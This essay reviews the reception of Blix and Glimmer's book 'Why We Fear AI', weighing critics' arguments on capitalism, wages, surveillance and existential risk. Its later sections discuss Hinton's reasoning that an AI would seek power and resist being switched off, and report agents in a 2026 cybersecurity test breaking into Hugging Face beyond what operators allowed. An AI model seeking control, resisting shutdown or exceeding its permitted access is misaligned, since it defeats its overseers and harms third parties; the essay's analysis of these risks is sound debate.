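# Reviews and reception of Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer's "Why We Fear AI"

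## What does the book argue, and who has responded to it?

*Why We Fear AI: On the Interpretation of Nightmares* is a short work of Marxist criticism by Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer. Common Notions, a small radical press, published it on 11 March 2025. The book is more about people's reactions to artificial intelligence (AI) than about the technology itself. Blix and Glimmer ask why stories of machines taking over or wiping out humanity have spread so far, and why people in very different positions find them convincing. They answer that these stories largely express fears of capitalism, and that a billionaire and a warehouse worker who tell the same story about AI may fear different things.

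Blix is a cognitive scientist in New York City who studies the syntax of human language. Glimmer is an industry researcher in Germany who works on machine learning. In Convergence's *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, a podcast interview for left-wing organizers, Blix recalled coming to language models out of technical curiosity and only later asking what they meant politically.

The book has five chapters in two parts. The two chapters of the first part discuss what AI and capitalism have in common. The second part covers the state's use of AI, AI in the economy, and the professionals whose work AI threatens.

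### A will that belongs to nobody

The introduction to *Why We Fear AI* (2025), by Blix and Glimmer, opens with worries about AI. Some are concrete, such as those of the screenwriters and actors who went on strike in 2023 and won contract limits on the use of AI. Others concern existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The heads of three of the largest AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

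Blix and Glimmer think marketing largely explains why people selling AI say it might destroy the world. Such talk makes the product seem powerful and crowds out complaints about energy use or discrimination. But people with nothing to sell also find the stories gripping. To explain this, Blix and Glimmer borrow a remark by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, that most fears about AI are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use technology against us. If Chiang is right, the owner of an AI company and a striking dock worker cannot be afraid of the same thing, since the owner is the one using the technology against others. The rest of the book tries to work out these differences through class analysis, which means explaining what people believe by their positions as owners, managers, professionals or workers.

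The first chapter begins with the oil industry. Hardly anyone at an oil company wants to wreck the climate, but if a chief executive stopped drilling, the share price would fall and the shareholders would appoint a replacement who would drill. Replacing everyone at the company would not change the result. The drive towards profit therefore looks like a will, but it belongs to nobody in particular. Blix and Glimmer draw on Marx's personification of capital, the idea that capitalists act out the demands of capital and cannot simply choose otherwise. They add an observation from the cultural critic Mark Fisher that people cannot help imagining that somebody is in charge, even when they know that nobody is.

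The argument then turns to large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as those behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that people read intentions into any text, even when a machine produced it, because ordinary conversation depends on guessing what the other person has in mind.

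Blix and Glimmer argue that people encounter a will in capitalism that belongs to no one, and imagine that will behind a chatbot's text, which has no author. The only technology with its own drive that people have met so far is technology as capital, so when they imagine a talking machine with desires, they give it capital's drive for more. Blix and Glimmer's example is the paperclip AI, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. They see this as the same story as the oil company's, except that the blame falls on the machine's intelligence instead of the profit motive.

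They call this a "suspicion", which is fair because the chapter contains no survey or experiment on what people have in mind when they picture a hostile AI. The chapter's explanation of why the story appeals could be right whether or not the danger is real.

### Five features of AI that the authors trace to capitalism

The second chapter is by far the longest in the first part. In it, Blix and Glimmer look for the likeness in the technology itself. *Promises and perils*, a reading note on the book blog Working Library, quotes the page where they list all five features together.

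Tools that their users cannot understand come first. A curious child could once open a transistor radio and look at the circuit, but a smartphone is glued shut. In Convergence, Blix said it would be bizarre to claim to know how to use a hammer but not how it works, yet people say this of computers every day. AI goes further, because even the engineers who train a model can describe the training without knowing quite what the model has learned.

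The next feature is hidden labor. A model's abilities are built from the writing of great numbers of people, who are no longer visible in the result. A closely related feature is enclosure, which turns common property into private property. Historians use the word for the fencing of common land. Blix and Glimmer apply it to companies that use public text to train AI, which they then own and sell access to. The fit is loose, as Blix partly admitted to Convergence, because the public still has the internet and the same material now "reappears" inside the machines.

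The fourth comparison is with bureaucracy. In a long review on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, Jim Loter describes the idea as an entity that bears no responsibility itself and shields its masters from theirs. Blix and Glimmer also claim that AI shares an ancestry with neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should govern as much of social life as possible. Part of their evidence is that the original paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, one of neoliberalism's founders.

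The last is the sense that "there is no alternative", a phrase associated with Margaret Thatcher's free-market policies. Blix's account of how this sense attaches to AI is the most inventive step in the chapter's argument. He argues that people have been told for decades to defer to experts, on everything from economic policy to email servers, and that the experts now say they don't understand AI either. With no expert left to defer to, and an AI that can talk, people can easily come to feel that there may be no alternative to whatever the AI itself "wants".

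One of these likenesses rests on a fact about the technology, since engineers cannot fully explain a trained model under any economic system. Another rests on promoters' repeated claim that AI is inevitable. Kirschenbaum, reviewing the book, singles out the structural likeness as its main contribution.

### Surveillance, wages and the fear of falling

The second part of the book turns from what AI resembles to how it is used. Its first chapter covers oppression and control, and Loter mentions warfare, policing and border control among the examples in this half of the book. Blix gave Convergence another example, the US State Department's use of a language model to scan foreign students' social media posts for speech about Palestine. Such a model makes many mistakes, but Blix argued that a crude system can serve repression better than an accurate one, because people who can't tell which words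 will lose them a visa censor themselves far more widely than they would under a precise rule.

Blix and Glimmer's main concern about AI at work is deskilling, by which they mean reducing the bargaining power and pay that a skill brings, whether or not workers know less. In *Response to Villarreal on AI* (2025), they give the example of reading and writing, which were rare skills that commanded a special wage until everyone learned them. Machines can have the same effect. A metalworker who could cut complicated parts by hand was expensive to employ until computer-controlled machine tools took over the difficult part of the job. The worker might still know everything about cutting metal, but could no longer charge for that knowledge.

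Blix uses simple arithmetic to explain why firms pursue this. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and makes one part in that time. A machine that doubles the worker's speed cuts the labor cost of a part to $15. So does a machine that lets the firm hire somebody else at $15 an hour to work at the old speed. The two changes look the same on the balance sheet, although the first makes society richer and the second makes a worker poorer. A second note from A Working Library quotes a passage from the book saying that the "productivity" companies talk about comes with automated supervision and lower wages.

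*Why We Fear AI* uses Amazon's warehouses to connect its economic argument to the nightmares about AI. Software there analyzes video of workers putting goods into storage and scores how well they do it, a judgment a human supervisor used to make. For these workers, a story about machines taking over is close to a description of the job, even though managers still receive the scores and the company's owners still take the profit.

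Blix and Glimmer argue that professionals and managers have a different reason to fear AI, in a passage that Nicolas Villarreal quotes in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (2025). They write that Amazon first automated the job of watching people stow goods, which is easier to automate than the stowing itself and has higher status. They say that this watching system, rather than a stowing robot, calls to mind Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, because people near the top of a hierarchy believe their intelligence earned them their place and find the thought of being treated like the people at the bottom "as scary as the thought of death".

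This is the book's boldest claim and its least supported. It describes what a large group of people feel, but the passage supports it with an argument about one company's warehouses. Villarreal doubts that surveillance software even scares people more than robots do.

An early publisher's description, which the bookseller Firestorm still carries, gives the plainest version of the class reading. In it, an AI uprising stands for workers' fear of being ruled by the things they have made, but it can equally stand for the fear of revolution among those with something to lose from one. Blix also thinks that if AI now threatens both the pay of teachers, therapists and programmers and the quality of the work they are proud of, organizers have a chance to draw into the labor movement people who have so far done fairly well out of capitalism.

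### The responses

The book's reception centers on two full reviews. Villarreal's mixed review appeared in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut* on 28 May 2025. Villarreal recommends the book as a guide to what the theoretical left currently thinks about AI, but complains that the theoretical left is not curious enough about the technology. Blix and Glimmer replied in a letter, much of it about skills and wages, which *Cosmonaut* published on 26 August 2025. The other review, by Matthew Kirschenbaum, appeared in *Critical Inquiry*, a well-known humanities journal. According to the journal, Kirschenbaum holds a chair in artificial intelligence and English at the University of Virginia. His is the only review listed on Blix's page for the book. Searches of the web, news sites and German-language sources found no review in a large newspaper and no second review in an academic journal, though one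 may exist.

Common Notions prints a favorable excerpt from Kirschenbaum on its page for the book, next to three endorsements. Unlike a journal reviewer, who is free to criticize a book, an endorser supplies praise that the publisher prints to sell it. The endorsers are Shannon Vallor, author of *The AI Mirror*, Nick Couldry, co-author of *Data Grab*, and Jathan Sadowski, author of *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, all critical books about technology. Their endorsements show that established critics were glad to be associated with a book by two first-time authors from a small press, but not how readers inclined to disagree received it.

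Sadowski also co-hosts the podcast This Machine Kills, which had Blix as a guest for *405. AI is the Demon God of Capital*. Several other programs also hosted Blix. Liberal Currents' *Half the Answer #11* came out on 9 May 2025, before either side of the *Cosmonaut* exchange, and the Convergence interview seems to date from that summer. The newsletter Blood in the Machine also ran an interview. These interviews are useful mainly for learning what the authors think, since the hosts had mostly invited Blix to explain the book, not to defend it. In the Convergence episode, the host agrees with nearly everything, and it is Blix who warns against dismissing AI as mere hype.

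Some readers have applied the book's ideas without setting out to evaluate it. The two notes on A Working Library extend passages from it, for instance to a copywriter who keeps a writing job but earns less because so many others could now do it. *Why We Fear AI, a conversation with Hagen Blix (and stickers)* (2026), the AI Skeptics Reading Group's newsletter of 23 April, appeared more than a year after the book. In it, the group invited members to a discussion with Blix that evening and asked how the book's view of AI as a weapon against wages might help recruit people to a "new luddite movement".

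Then there are the ratings. In May 2026 Goodreads showed 39 of them:

| Stars | Ratings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |

The book's mean rating from 39 readers is about 4.05. We can conclude very little from this, because these readers chose to read a Marxist book about AI and then chose to rate it, and without the three one-star ratings the mean would be 4.31. The ten written reviews are more informative. They range from a reader who thought the book a must-read to one who called Marxism "a completely unserious ideology". One of the favorable readers had found the book through Blix's appearance on This Machine Kills.

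## What did reviewers value in its class analysis, and what did they dispute?

Kirschenbaum gives the book's analysis its highest praise. In the passage of his *Critical Inquiry* review that the publisher, Common Notions, prints, he calls *Why We Fear AI* "perhaps the first book" to find a "real structural homology" between capitalism and AI. Because the publisher chose the passage, we can't tell from it whether he also had complaints.

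A structural homology is a stronger claim than an analogy because it means that two things have the same internal arrangement. Saying that companies and computers are both heartless is an analogy, and little follows from it. In the homology between companies and language models, something people did becomes a property of a thing that somebody else owns. A company's profit comes from the work of many people and belongs to the owners, and a language model's abilities come from the writing of many people and belong to the company that trained it.

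Kirschenbaum adds that AI develops inside capitalist institutions, which then come to operate through it. His example is the Trump administration's directives on national AI policy. He concludes that an AI future is "no more but also no less" inevitable than capitalism.

He is sensible to say "perhaps", because Marxist theorists have made similar claims before. Alfred Sohn-Rethel connected the abstract ideas of Greek philosophy with the first minted coins, and Seb Franklin has compared the form of economic value with the form of digital information. Blix and Glimmer may still be the first to devote a book to such a claim about AI.

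Loter, who wrote the long Goodreads review, doubts what Kirschenbaum praises. Loter thinks the five comparisons describe how people talk about AI better than they describe how AI operates, and that Blix and Glimmer sometimes fail to distinguish the two. This criticism seems right about bureaucracy, because a model shields a manager from blame only if the organization has agreed to treat the model's output as the decision. The criticism is less convincing about hidden labor, since nobody could have trained the model without the text.

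### Ten engineers and one salary

Some readers who disliked much of the rest of the book still valued its account of work. One Goodreads reviewer called the book's approach reductive in January 2026 but found its view of AI as a way to make workers replaceable "insightful".

Mandy Brown, who writes A Working Library, has engaged most with the book's class analysis. Brown was already critical of AI. Six months before the book came out, Brown (2024) quoted Ted Chiang's description of AI as "a fundamentally dehumanizing technology".

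Working Library's *Ten times* starts from the word "productivity", which Brown thinks workers and companies use differently. Workers usually mean that they get more done in a day, while companies usually mean that the same work costs them less, which they can achieve by paying fewer managers. Brown mentions software engineers whose employers count the code changes they submit, and doctors whose employers track their patients' blood pressure. These measurements replace a supervisor's judgment, and eventually the company may not need the supervisor.

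Brown quotes the book on the "10x engineer", the software industry's legendary programmer who is worth ten ordinary ones. Blix and Glimmer say the value this person "adds" is the wages of the nine people the company no longer employs.

Suppose a firm pays ten engineers $100,000 a year each. With AI tools, one of them can do all the work, so the firm dismisses the other nine. The remaining engineer now produces ten times as much for the same salary. The firm sells the same software at the same price, so it keeps the $900,000 a year it used to pay the others, minus the cost of the tools.

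Brown adds that the last engineer might hope to claim some of that $900,000, but nine unemployed colleagues can use the same tools. If one of them offers to do the job for $80,000, the last engineer's salary falls too.

This arithmetic holds only if the firm has no use for more software than it already makes. If cheaper software brought in ten times as many orders, the firm would need all ten engineers.

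Brown makes a similar argument about inevitability. In the earlier note on A Working Library, she reads the common warning to learn AI or be left behind as an admission that a great many people will be left behind. She doubts that those who do learn it will be safe for long, because the more they use an AI system, the more data it has for imitating their work. She gives no example of this prediction coming true.

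Technology journalist Brian Merchant was a sympathetic host when he interviewed Blix for the newsletter Blood in the Machine about AI as an attack on wages. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that had Merchant on its podcast, says he has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. According to Carnegie, he sees a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new technology to "deskill and destabilize workers". His interviews with these workers provide a kind of evidence the book mostly lacks, although interviews with people whose jobs AI has disrupted can't show how common disruption is.

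The organizer of the AI Skeptics Reading Group took a practical lesson from another Blix interview, on the podcast The Data Fix. The organizer recalled Blix saying that a boss can threaten to replace workers with someone who uses AI to make something "70% as good for 20% of the price". The threat can push wages down even if the boss never carries it out.

### Can capitalists choose otherwise?

Villarreal accepts much of this. He thinks the book describes workplace surveillance correctly, and he likes its example of cheap outsourced workers who watch other workers, who watch the people on the factory floor. But he rejects the underlying theory, the personification of capital. He thinks history has refuted the book's claim that no chief executive is "properly free to will otherwise".

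Villarreal's argument depends on a Marxist theory of why profits fall. If owners put a growing share of their income into machines and buildings, then, other things being equal, the rate of profit goes down. Villarreal believes that by 1979 capitalism could not industrialize any further without ruining the capitalists, who saved themselves by investing less and letting industry decay. He says they could do this because competition among them was weak enough for them to hold back together. On his account, then, capitalists can defy the logic of capital when it threatens them as a class.

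In their letter, Blix and Glimmer say they follow Marx in taking for granted that the logic of capital rules capitalists too, and that they can't settle the matter with someone who believes he has disproved Marx.

I think much of the disagreement is about what the "logic of capital" requires.

Villarreal is talking about investing and building up production, while Blix and Glimmer's first chapter is mostly about pursuing profit. An owner who closes a factory because the money earns more elsewhere is still pursuing profit, so the decline of industry after 1979 doesn't refute their example of the oil executive who can't stop drilling. It does count against their stronger claim that capital must keep growing or cease to be capital. Villarreal's point about acting together also matters, because a few dominant firms might manage the kind of restraint that would get any single executive fired.

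The dispute makes little difference to the analysis of AI at work. Villarreal grants that the book mostly uses the idea to describe the pressure to automate, and he agrees that this pressure is real.

### Who has lost the text?

Blix and Glimmer's argument about enclosure holds up less well. Villarreal points out, as Blix partly conceded to Convergence, that the text an AI company copies usually stays where it was. He also doubts that the trained model keeps much from the public, because anyone can read a chatbot's answers and recognize the human culture they came from, researchers are learning to interpret the numbers inside the models, and many models are open source, including some of the most advanced. Blix and Glimmer don't answer this in their letter.

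A blogger whose work an AI company copies may lose paying customers to the AI. That loss is serious, but the book's argument about wages explains it better than the comparison with enclosure does, because copying a blog doesn't shut anyone out of it the way a landlord's fence shut villagers' animals out of a common.

Villarreal also accuses the book of deferring to intellectual property, which he thinks has no place in a left-wing critique. Blix and Glimmer reply that they only described how AI companies "crawled, torrented, scraped, and occasionally even bought or licensed" their training text without caring whether it was for sale. They care about the resulting lawsuits because these show where people's interests conflict and where unlikely allies might find each other. They suspect Villarreal of holding them responsible for the views of other AI critics, and they also object to critics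 who shame students for using AI when the students are reacting to the devaluation of their education.

Their denial is convincing, because describing a fight over property doesn't mean siding with the owners. But it exposes another weakness in the comparison with enclosure. A copyrighted novel was already private property when the AI company copied it, so the company can't have turned it from common into private property. The comparison suits Wikipedia much better, and Blix told Convergence that early language models usually trained on little else.

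### Does a skill pay less once it is easy to learn?

Villarreal also rejects what he takes to be the book's prediction, that AI will only make people more ignorant and less able to act. With the help of an LLM, he wrote a program in a few days that saves web pages as e-books, in a programming language he hardly knew. He argues that such help matters most to people with little free time, and that it could make individual workers more capable "as political agents". He admits, however, that people who don't understand the limits of LLMs may end up knowing less.

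Blix and Glimmer call this "pure ideology" and compare it to what chief executives post on LinkedIn. That is unfair to Villarreal in one respect, because he was writing about politics as well as careers, and a worker who learns to program for a tenants' campaign isn't competing with anybody.

The rest of their answer is better. They deny predicting ignorance, and say that AI weakens the bargaining power that comes with a skill, as universal schooling did with literacy. Coding academies and free lessons were earlier attempts to do the same to programming. Villarreal's success fits this argument rather well, because if a chatbot can help him write a useful program within days, it can help many other people too, and employers will have less reason to pay extra for the ability.

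Villarreal also says that, "contrary to [Blix and Glimmer's] predictions", companies are using AI to keep smaller staffs of faster workers. But the book's passage on the 10x engineer describes exactly that.

The letter explains the fall in wages in two ways. The Marxist explanation distinguishes the work an engineer does from the price of hiring one, which depends on the labor needed to train, feed and house engineers. If AI shortens the training, the price falls. The other explanation uses ordinary supply and demand, so it doesn't need the labor theory of value, which holds that a good's value comes from the labor needed to make it. The difference matters because one hostile Goodreads reviewer dismissed nearly the whole book on the ground that this theory is wrong.

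Made-up numbers can test the supply-and-demand version. Let *w* be the wage and *Q* the number of workers hired for a skill. Employers will pay *w* = 100 − *Q*, so they hire more people when wages are lower. Workers will supply the skill at *w* = 20 + *Q*, so more of them offer it when wages are higher. Both conditions hold when *Q* is 40 and the wage is 60. The other rows of the table change one or both of these conditions.

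| Illustration | Demand | Supply | Wage | Workers hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 − *Q* | 20 + *Q* | 60 | 40 |
| The skill becomes easier to acquire | 100 − *Q* | 20 + *Q*/3 | 40 | 60 |
| The skill becomes easier and demand rises | 200 − *Q* | 20 + *Q*/3 | 65 | 135 |
| AI does some of the work itself | 80 − *Q* | 20 + *Q* | 50 | 30 |

Blix and Glimmer are right about the case in the letter, shown in the second row, where the wage falls by a third. But in the third row, employers want so much more of the skill that the wage ends up higher than it began. The conclusion therefore depends on demand, which the letter leaves out. Demand would have to grow a lot, though. Just to return the wage to 60, it would have to rise to *w* = 180 − *Q*, and employers would then hire 120 people instead of 40.

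Blix makes a similar omission in the Convergence interview. He accepts that new machines raise some people's pay, such as the pay of programmers who make computer-controlled cutting tools possible. But he argues that no firm would pay a programmer $20 more to save $15 on a machinist, and concludes that the overall result is impoverishment. That follows if the firm keeps making the same number of parts, but if cheaper parts sell in much larger numbers, it may need more machinists as well as the programmer.

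The second row also implies that if AI lowers wages by making a skill easier to acquire, more people should be using that skill at work than before. The letter doesn't mention this prediction, and the best American payroll data don't match it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the others, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Pay was affected much less. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work instead of assisting the worker.

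In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data up to June 2026 and put the gap for young workers at 19%. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no evidence of job losses across the economy. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

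These findings are closer to the last row of the table than to the second, especially if wages are slow to adjust. If the wage in that row stayed at 60, employers would hire only 20 people, and the whole change would appear in the number of jobs. The findings are also closer to the story of the 10x engineer than to the letter's story about literacy. Unlike the metalworker in Blix's favorite example, who was a skilled veteran, the people losing ground in the payroll data are beginners.

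This doesn't rule out lower wages. A young person who can't get a programming job may take a worse-paid one elsewhere, which wouldn't show up in data on programmers' pay. Wages in the exposed occupations may also fall later. But so far, the evidence that some young people lose or miss out on jobs because of AI is much stronger than the evidence that AI lowers pay in the way Blix and Glimmer describe.

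### Race and the errors of surveillance

A Goodreads reader who reviewed the book on 5 January 2026 valued its account of AI as an extension of the ruling class's wish to dominate and privatize, and praised its treatment of militarism, including the Israeli military's use of American AI. But the reader thought the second half lacked depth because it had no racial analysis, which they found "especially shocking" in a book that criticizes eugenics, social Darwinism and the police.

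Villarreal makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Blix and Glimmer spend too long on surveillance systems that make more errors about minorities. Engineers can measure such errors and will probably fix them if enough people object. The police will then have accurate facial recognition and a good answer to their critics. Villarreal wants an argument against police surveillance that would still hold once the systems are accurate.

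The two complaints are compatible, because a book can discuss biased software at length without explaining how race affects who does the worst-paid work or whom the police watch. A facial recognition system with equal error rates for everyone would still lead to more stops in the neighborhoods where the police use it most. An analysis of race along those lines would also give Villarreal much of what he asks for, because it wouldn't depend on the software making mistakes.

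## Does the book take AI risk and AI capabilities seriously enough?

Villarreal found the book's explanation of why people fear AI disappointing. He thinks anxiety about losing class status is "a bit too neat" as an answer, and that Blix and Glimmer never deal with the arguments of the people who fear AI most.

Many of those people belong to the rationalist movement, an online community whose best-known forum is LessWrong. Villarreal says they have produced a large body of essays and videos on why advanced AI would get out of control, and that this ideology "isn't really taken seriously anywhere in the book". He also disputes that the ideas came from Silicon Valley professionals defending their rank. He says they took shape almost 20 years ago among isolated teenagers who liked science and met on forums.

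He cites no source for this history, and teenagers who like science often grow up to be well-paid programmers. But the timing supports him, because if people worked out these arguments long before AI threatened any programmer's job, fear for those jobs can't explain where the arguments came from. It might still explain why so many professionals find them convincing now.

Villarreal seems to think the safety writers are wrong but worth answering. In his newsletter, *Pre-History of an Encounter*, he criticizes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have any goal. In another essay there, he denies that a superintelligence would resemble a perfectly rational agent.

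Blix and Glimmer don't respond to this charge in their letter. They come closest when they quote, with approval, an older article in which Villarreal himself dismissed the "wild apocalyptic and utopian fantasies of bourgeois technologists". The quotation is effective in debate, but Villarreal has written essays on why he rejects the safety writers' arguments, and he complains that Blix and Glimmer didn't do that work.

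### Hinton and the potatoes

The most detailed objection to the book's treatment of risk comes from an unnamed reader's Goodreads review of 2 January 2026. The reader, who liked the book's account of replaceable workers, complains that Blix and Glimmer start from the premise that existential risk is absurd and then psychoanalyze the people who believe in it.

The main example is an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural network research, that more intelligent things generally control less intelligent ones. According to the reader, Blix and Glimmer treat this as a claim about individuals in a society, which would make it flattering to people at the top but false, since plenty of brilliant people work for dull bosses. The reader insists that Hinton means species. Blix and Glimmer apparently concede that he may, but respond only by asking who can say whether people control potatoes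 or potatoes control people.

Hinton's other remarks support the reader. Hogg (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Hinton expected AI to make humans the second most intelligent beings on the planet. In an interview retold in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he says the arrival of AI humbles humanity as the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin did. Those discoveries changed ideas about humanity's place in nature, not about whether engineers rank above warehouse workers.

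The book's introduction and first chapter don't name Hinton, although he is presumably one of the "at least two" Nobel laureates that Blix and Glimmer count among the signatories of the extinction statement. The disputed passage comes later, in what the host of Convergence called a "good long look" at him. If the reader describes it fairly, the potato argument fails. Farmers have spread the potato around the world, so in one sense it has benefited greatly from people, but people decide which potatoes to plant and when to dig them up. Chickens have prospered in the same sense, and few people would be reassured to hear that a superintelligent machine planned to keep humans the way humans keep chickens.

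The reader also objects to the suggestion that Hinton's fears unconsciously justify his class position, and says that Hinton regularly advocates socialism. But socialists can have class interests too, so this doesn't settle the matter. The better reply is that Hinton has given a reason anyone can examine without knowing his motives. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman (2023) quotes him as saying that getting more control is a "very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". Whether a machine was told to cure a disease or make paperclips, it would do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch it off.

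Blix and Glimmer have the beginnings of an answer to this. Loter's review on Goodreads quotes them as saying that we already know what causes climate change, and that capitalism, not a shortage of intelligence, prevents us from stopping it. If intelligence brings so little power, a very intelligent machine might be less dangerous than Hinton thinks. This is a much better argument than the potato argument because it is about what intelligence can do. Its weakness is that climate scientists are a scattered profession with other jobs to do and no army, while thousands of copies of one AI could work together on a single plan.

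### Explaining a fear and refuting it

Blix and Glimmer argue that stories of an AI takeover grip people because the stories resemble life under capitalism. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that AI itself poses no such danger.

Suppose that, leaving popular fears aside, someone puts the chance of AI escaping human control at 10%. They then learn that, because of how people live and work, they would be equally likely to tell frightening stories about AI whether or not the danger was real. The stories are therefore not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10%. Lowering it would require an argument about AI itself.

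The first chapter discusses climate change, a real danger that capitalism produces. Blix and Glimmer warn that, at the current rate, the world will pass 1.5 °C of warming within about six years. They also quote the excuse executives use when profit conflicts with conscience, "If we don't do it, someone else will." The head of an AI company could say the same about a model the company wasn't sure it could control. A Marxist could therefore accept everything the chapter says about oil and conclude that AI is more dangerous than the safety writers think, since competition forces companies to build it.

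The paperclip story doesn't help decide the matter either. Blix and Glimmer call its focus on superintelligence a "false identification". But Hinton's argument also implies that a paperclip machine would behave like an oil company. Anything that pursues one goal without limit, whether a company or a computer, has a use for more of everything.

In the introduction and first chapter, Blix and Glimmer never state that AI cannot escape human control. They voice a "suspicion" that talk of superintelligence is "often, really," talk about AI as capital, and they say only that we "may be" giving capitalism a human face. Elsewhere they are less careful. They describe machine learning as useful and sometimes impressive but "hardly the stuff of nightmares". They count themselves among those who think the scaremongering is part of a sales pitch, and they warn that a badly told AI story can hide "the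 real mechanisms that threaten us". But deciding which threats are real requires judging whether the safety writers' forecast is any good.

The best defense of the book is that interpreting a story is different from assessing a forecast. Blix and Glimmer say they are writing about why people react to AI as they do, and their subtitle echoes Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams*. A film historian can explain why radioactive monsters were so common in 1950s films without estimating the chance of nuclear war. This defense works for most of the first chapter, but not for the verdict on the paperclip story or, if the Goodreads reader is right, for the treatment of Hinton, who is making a forecast and giving reasons for it.

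Events since publication make it harder to set the forecast aside. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was nowhere near extinction, and it doesn't settle whether the agents wanted anything in the sense that people do. But in the first chapter, Blix and Glimmer explain the apparent will of a talking machine as something readers project onto its text, and the break-in happened regardless of how anyone read the agents' text. The agents pursued a goal by means their operators hadn't allowed, which is the kind of behavior safety writers warn about.

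### Whose fear is it?

Amazon's worker-scoring software reminds Blix and Glimmer of Skynet more than a robot that stows goods would. Villarreal replies by pointing to the comments under YouTube videos from Boston Dynamics, a company that makes walking robots. He thinks people fear "general capabilities that could be used arbitrarily by any agent", so more dexterous robots frighten them more. He finds support in the book's passing remark that fear of robots comes from fear of lower-class uprisings. In his view, rulers fear an uprising because human abilities are so general that the people below them could take their place.

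YouTube comments are poor evidence because viewers of robot videos aren't comparing the robots with warehouse software they have never seen. Skynet is also inconclusive, because in the *Terminator* films it is a computer system that commands robots to kill, so audiences see both software and robots.

Polls are a little more useful. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Professionals and managers make up far less than 73% of the population, so their fear of falling can explain only part of this concern. The Goodreads reader complains that the book largely ignores working-class fears of losing control of AI. That seems too harsh, given what Blix and Glimmer say about warehouse workers who are already managed by a machine.

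In the same poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. This fits Ted Chiang's remark that people fear what capitalism will do to them with technology, but only loosely, because respondents could have been thinking of hackers or a foreign army. The finding that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies may matter more.

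Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans with lower incomes tended to view AI as a threat and those with higher incomes as a benefit. Fox News (2026) found that 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavorable view of AI, making them one of the groups most hostile to it. These results fit a broad class analysis, in which people with less to gain from a technology like it less, but not the narrower idea that people near the top are especially likely to dread AI. However, both polls measured opinions of AI in general, and someone can dislike AI without expecting it to kill everybody.

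YouGov provides the closest thing to a comparison of concern about extinction by occupation. It found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of Americans overall. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop it.

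Blix and Glimmer claim that different classes fear the same story for different reasons, so similar levels of fear across classes don't refute them. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask programmers and warehouse workers, for example, what they imagine when they think of AI taking over, rather than just whether they are afraid.

Politics may matter more than either income or occupation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals can't have changed their class position enough in three years to explain that rise.

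"Nightmare" may also be the wrong word. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many of the 27% don't quite believe their own answer. Or perhaps they feel that nothing can be done, which Blix and Glimmer would expect of people who have heard for decades that there is no alternative.

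### What AI can do

Villarreal credits Blix and Glimmer with understanding the technology better than many left-wing theorists, but he finds them lacking in curiosity. He says they treat AI as a direct continuation of enclosure, neoliberalism and Taylorism, the management method of splitting jobs into small, closely controlled steps. In his view, they show little interest in how AI might break with earlier trends or what it might reveal about human thought. The title of his review uses one of their own phrases to criticize them. They say AI serves up a "pre-digestion of the status quo" as our own thoughts, and he says their reliance on familiar theory does the same.

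Blix's own comments partly support his view. He told Convergence that anyone who wants to read only one book on what AI is about should probably choose Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). In the letter, Blix and Glimmer explain that they care not only about what a tool can do, but also about how its abilities will affect the working class, including who will lose bargaining power and who might become an ally. That is a reasonable subject, but it still requires an accurate understanding of those abilities.

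Blix and Glimmer's claim that AI is incomprehensible even to its makers holds up fairly well against Villarreal's objections. Anyone can read a chatbot's answers, as he says, but understanding an answer doesn't tell them why the model gave it. He also cites Anthropic's work on tracing a model's reasoning and a 2024 design called Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which he thinks could make scientific uses of AI easier to understand. But researchers wouldn't need this work if they already understood the models. That lack of understanding supports Blix and Glimmer's claim, but it is also one of the safety writers' best reasons for worrying.

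Blix and Glimmer have fared less well in the argument about quality. Villarreal doubts their claim that AI will only make products worse. In reply, they predict that AI will follow IKEA and fast fashion, which captured huge markets because their low prices led buyers to accept lower quality. AI could therefore push wages down even if it "does not work properly".

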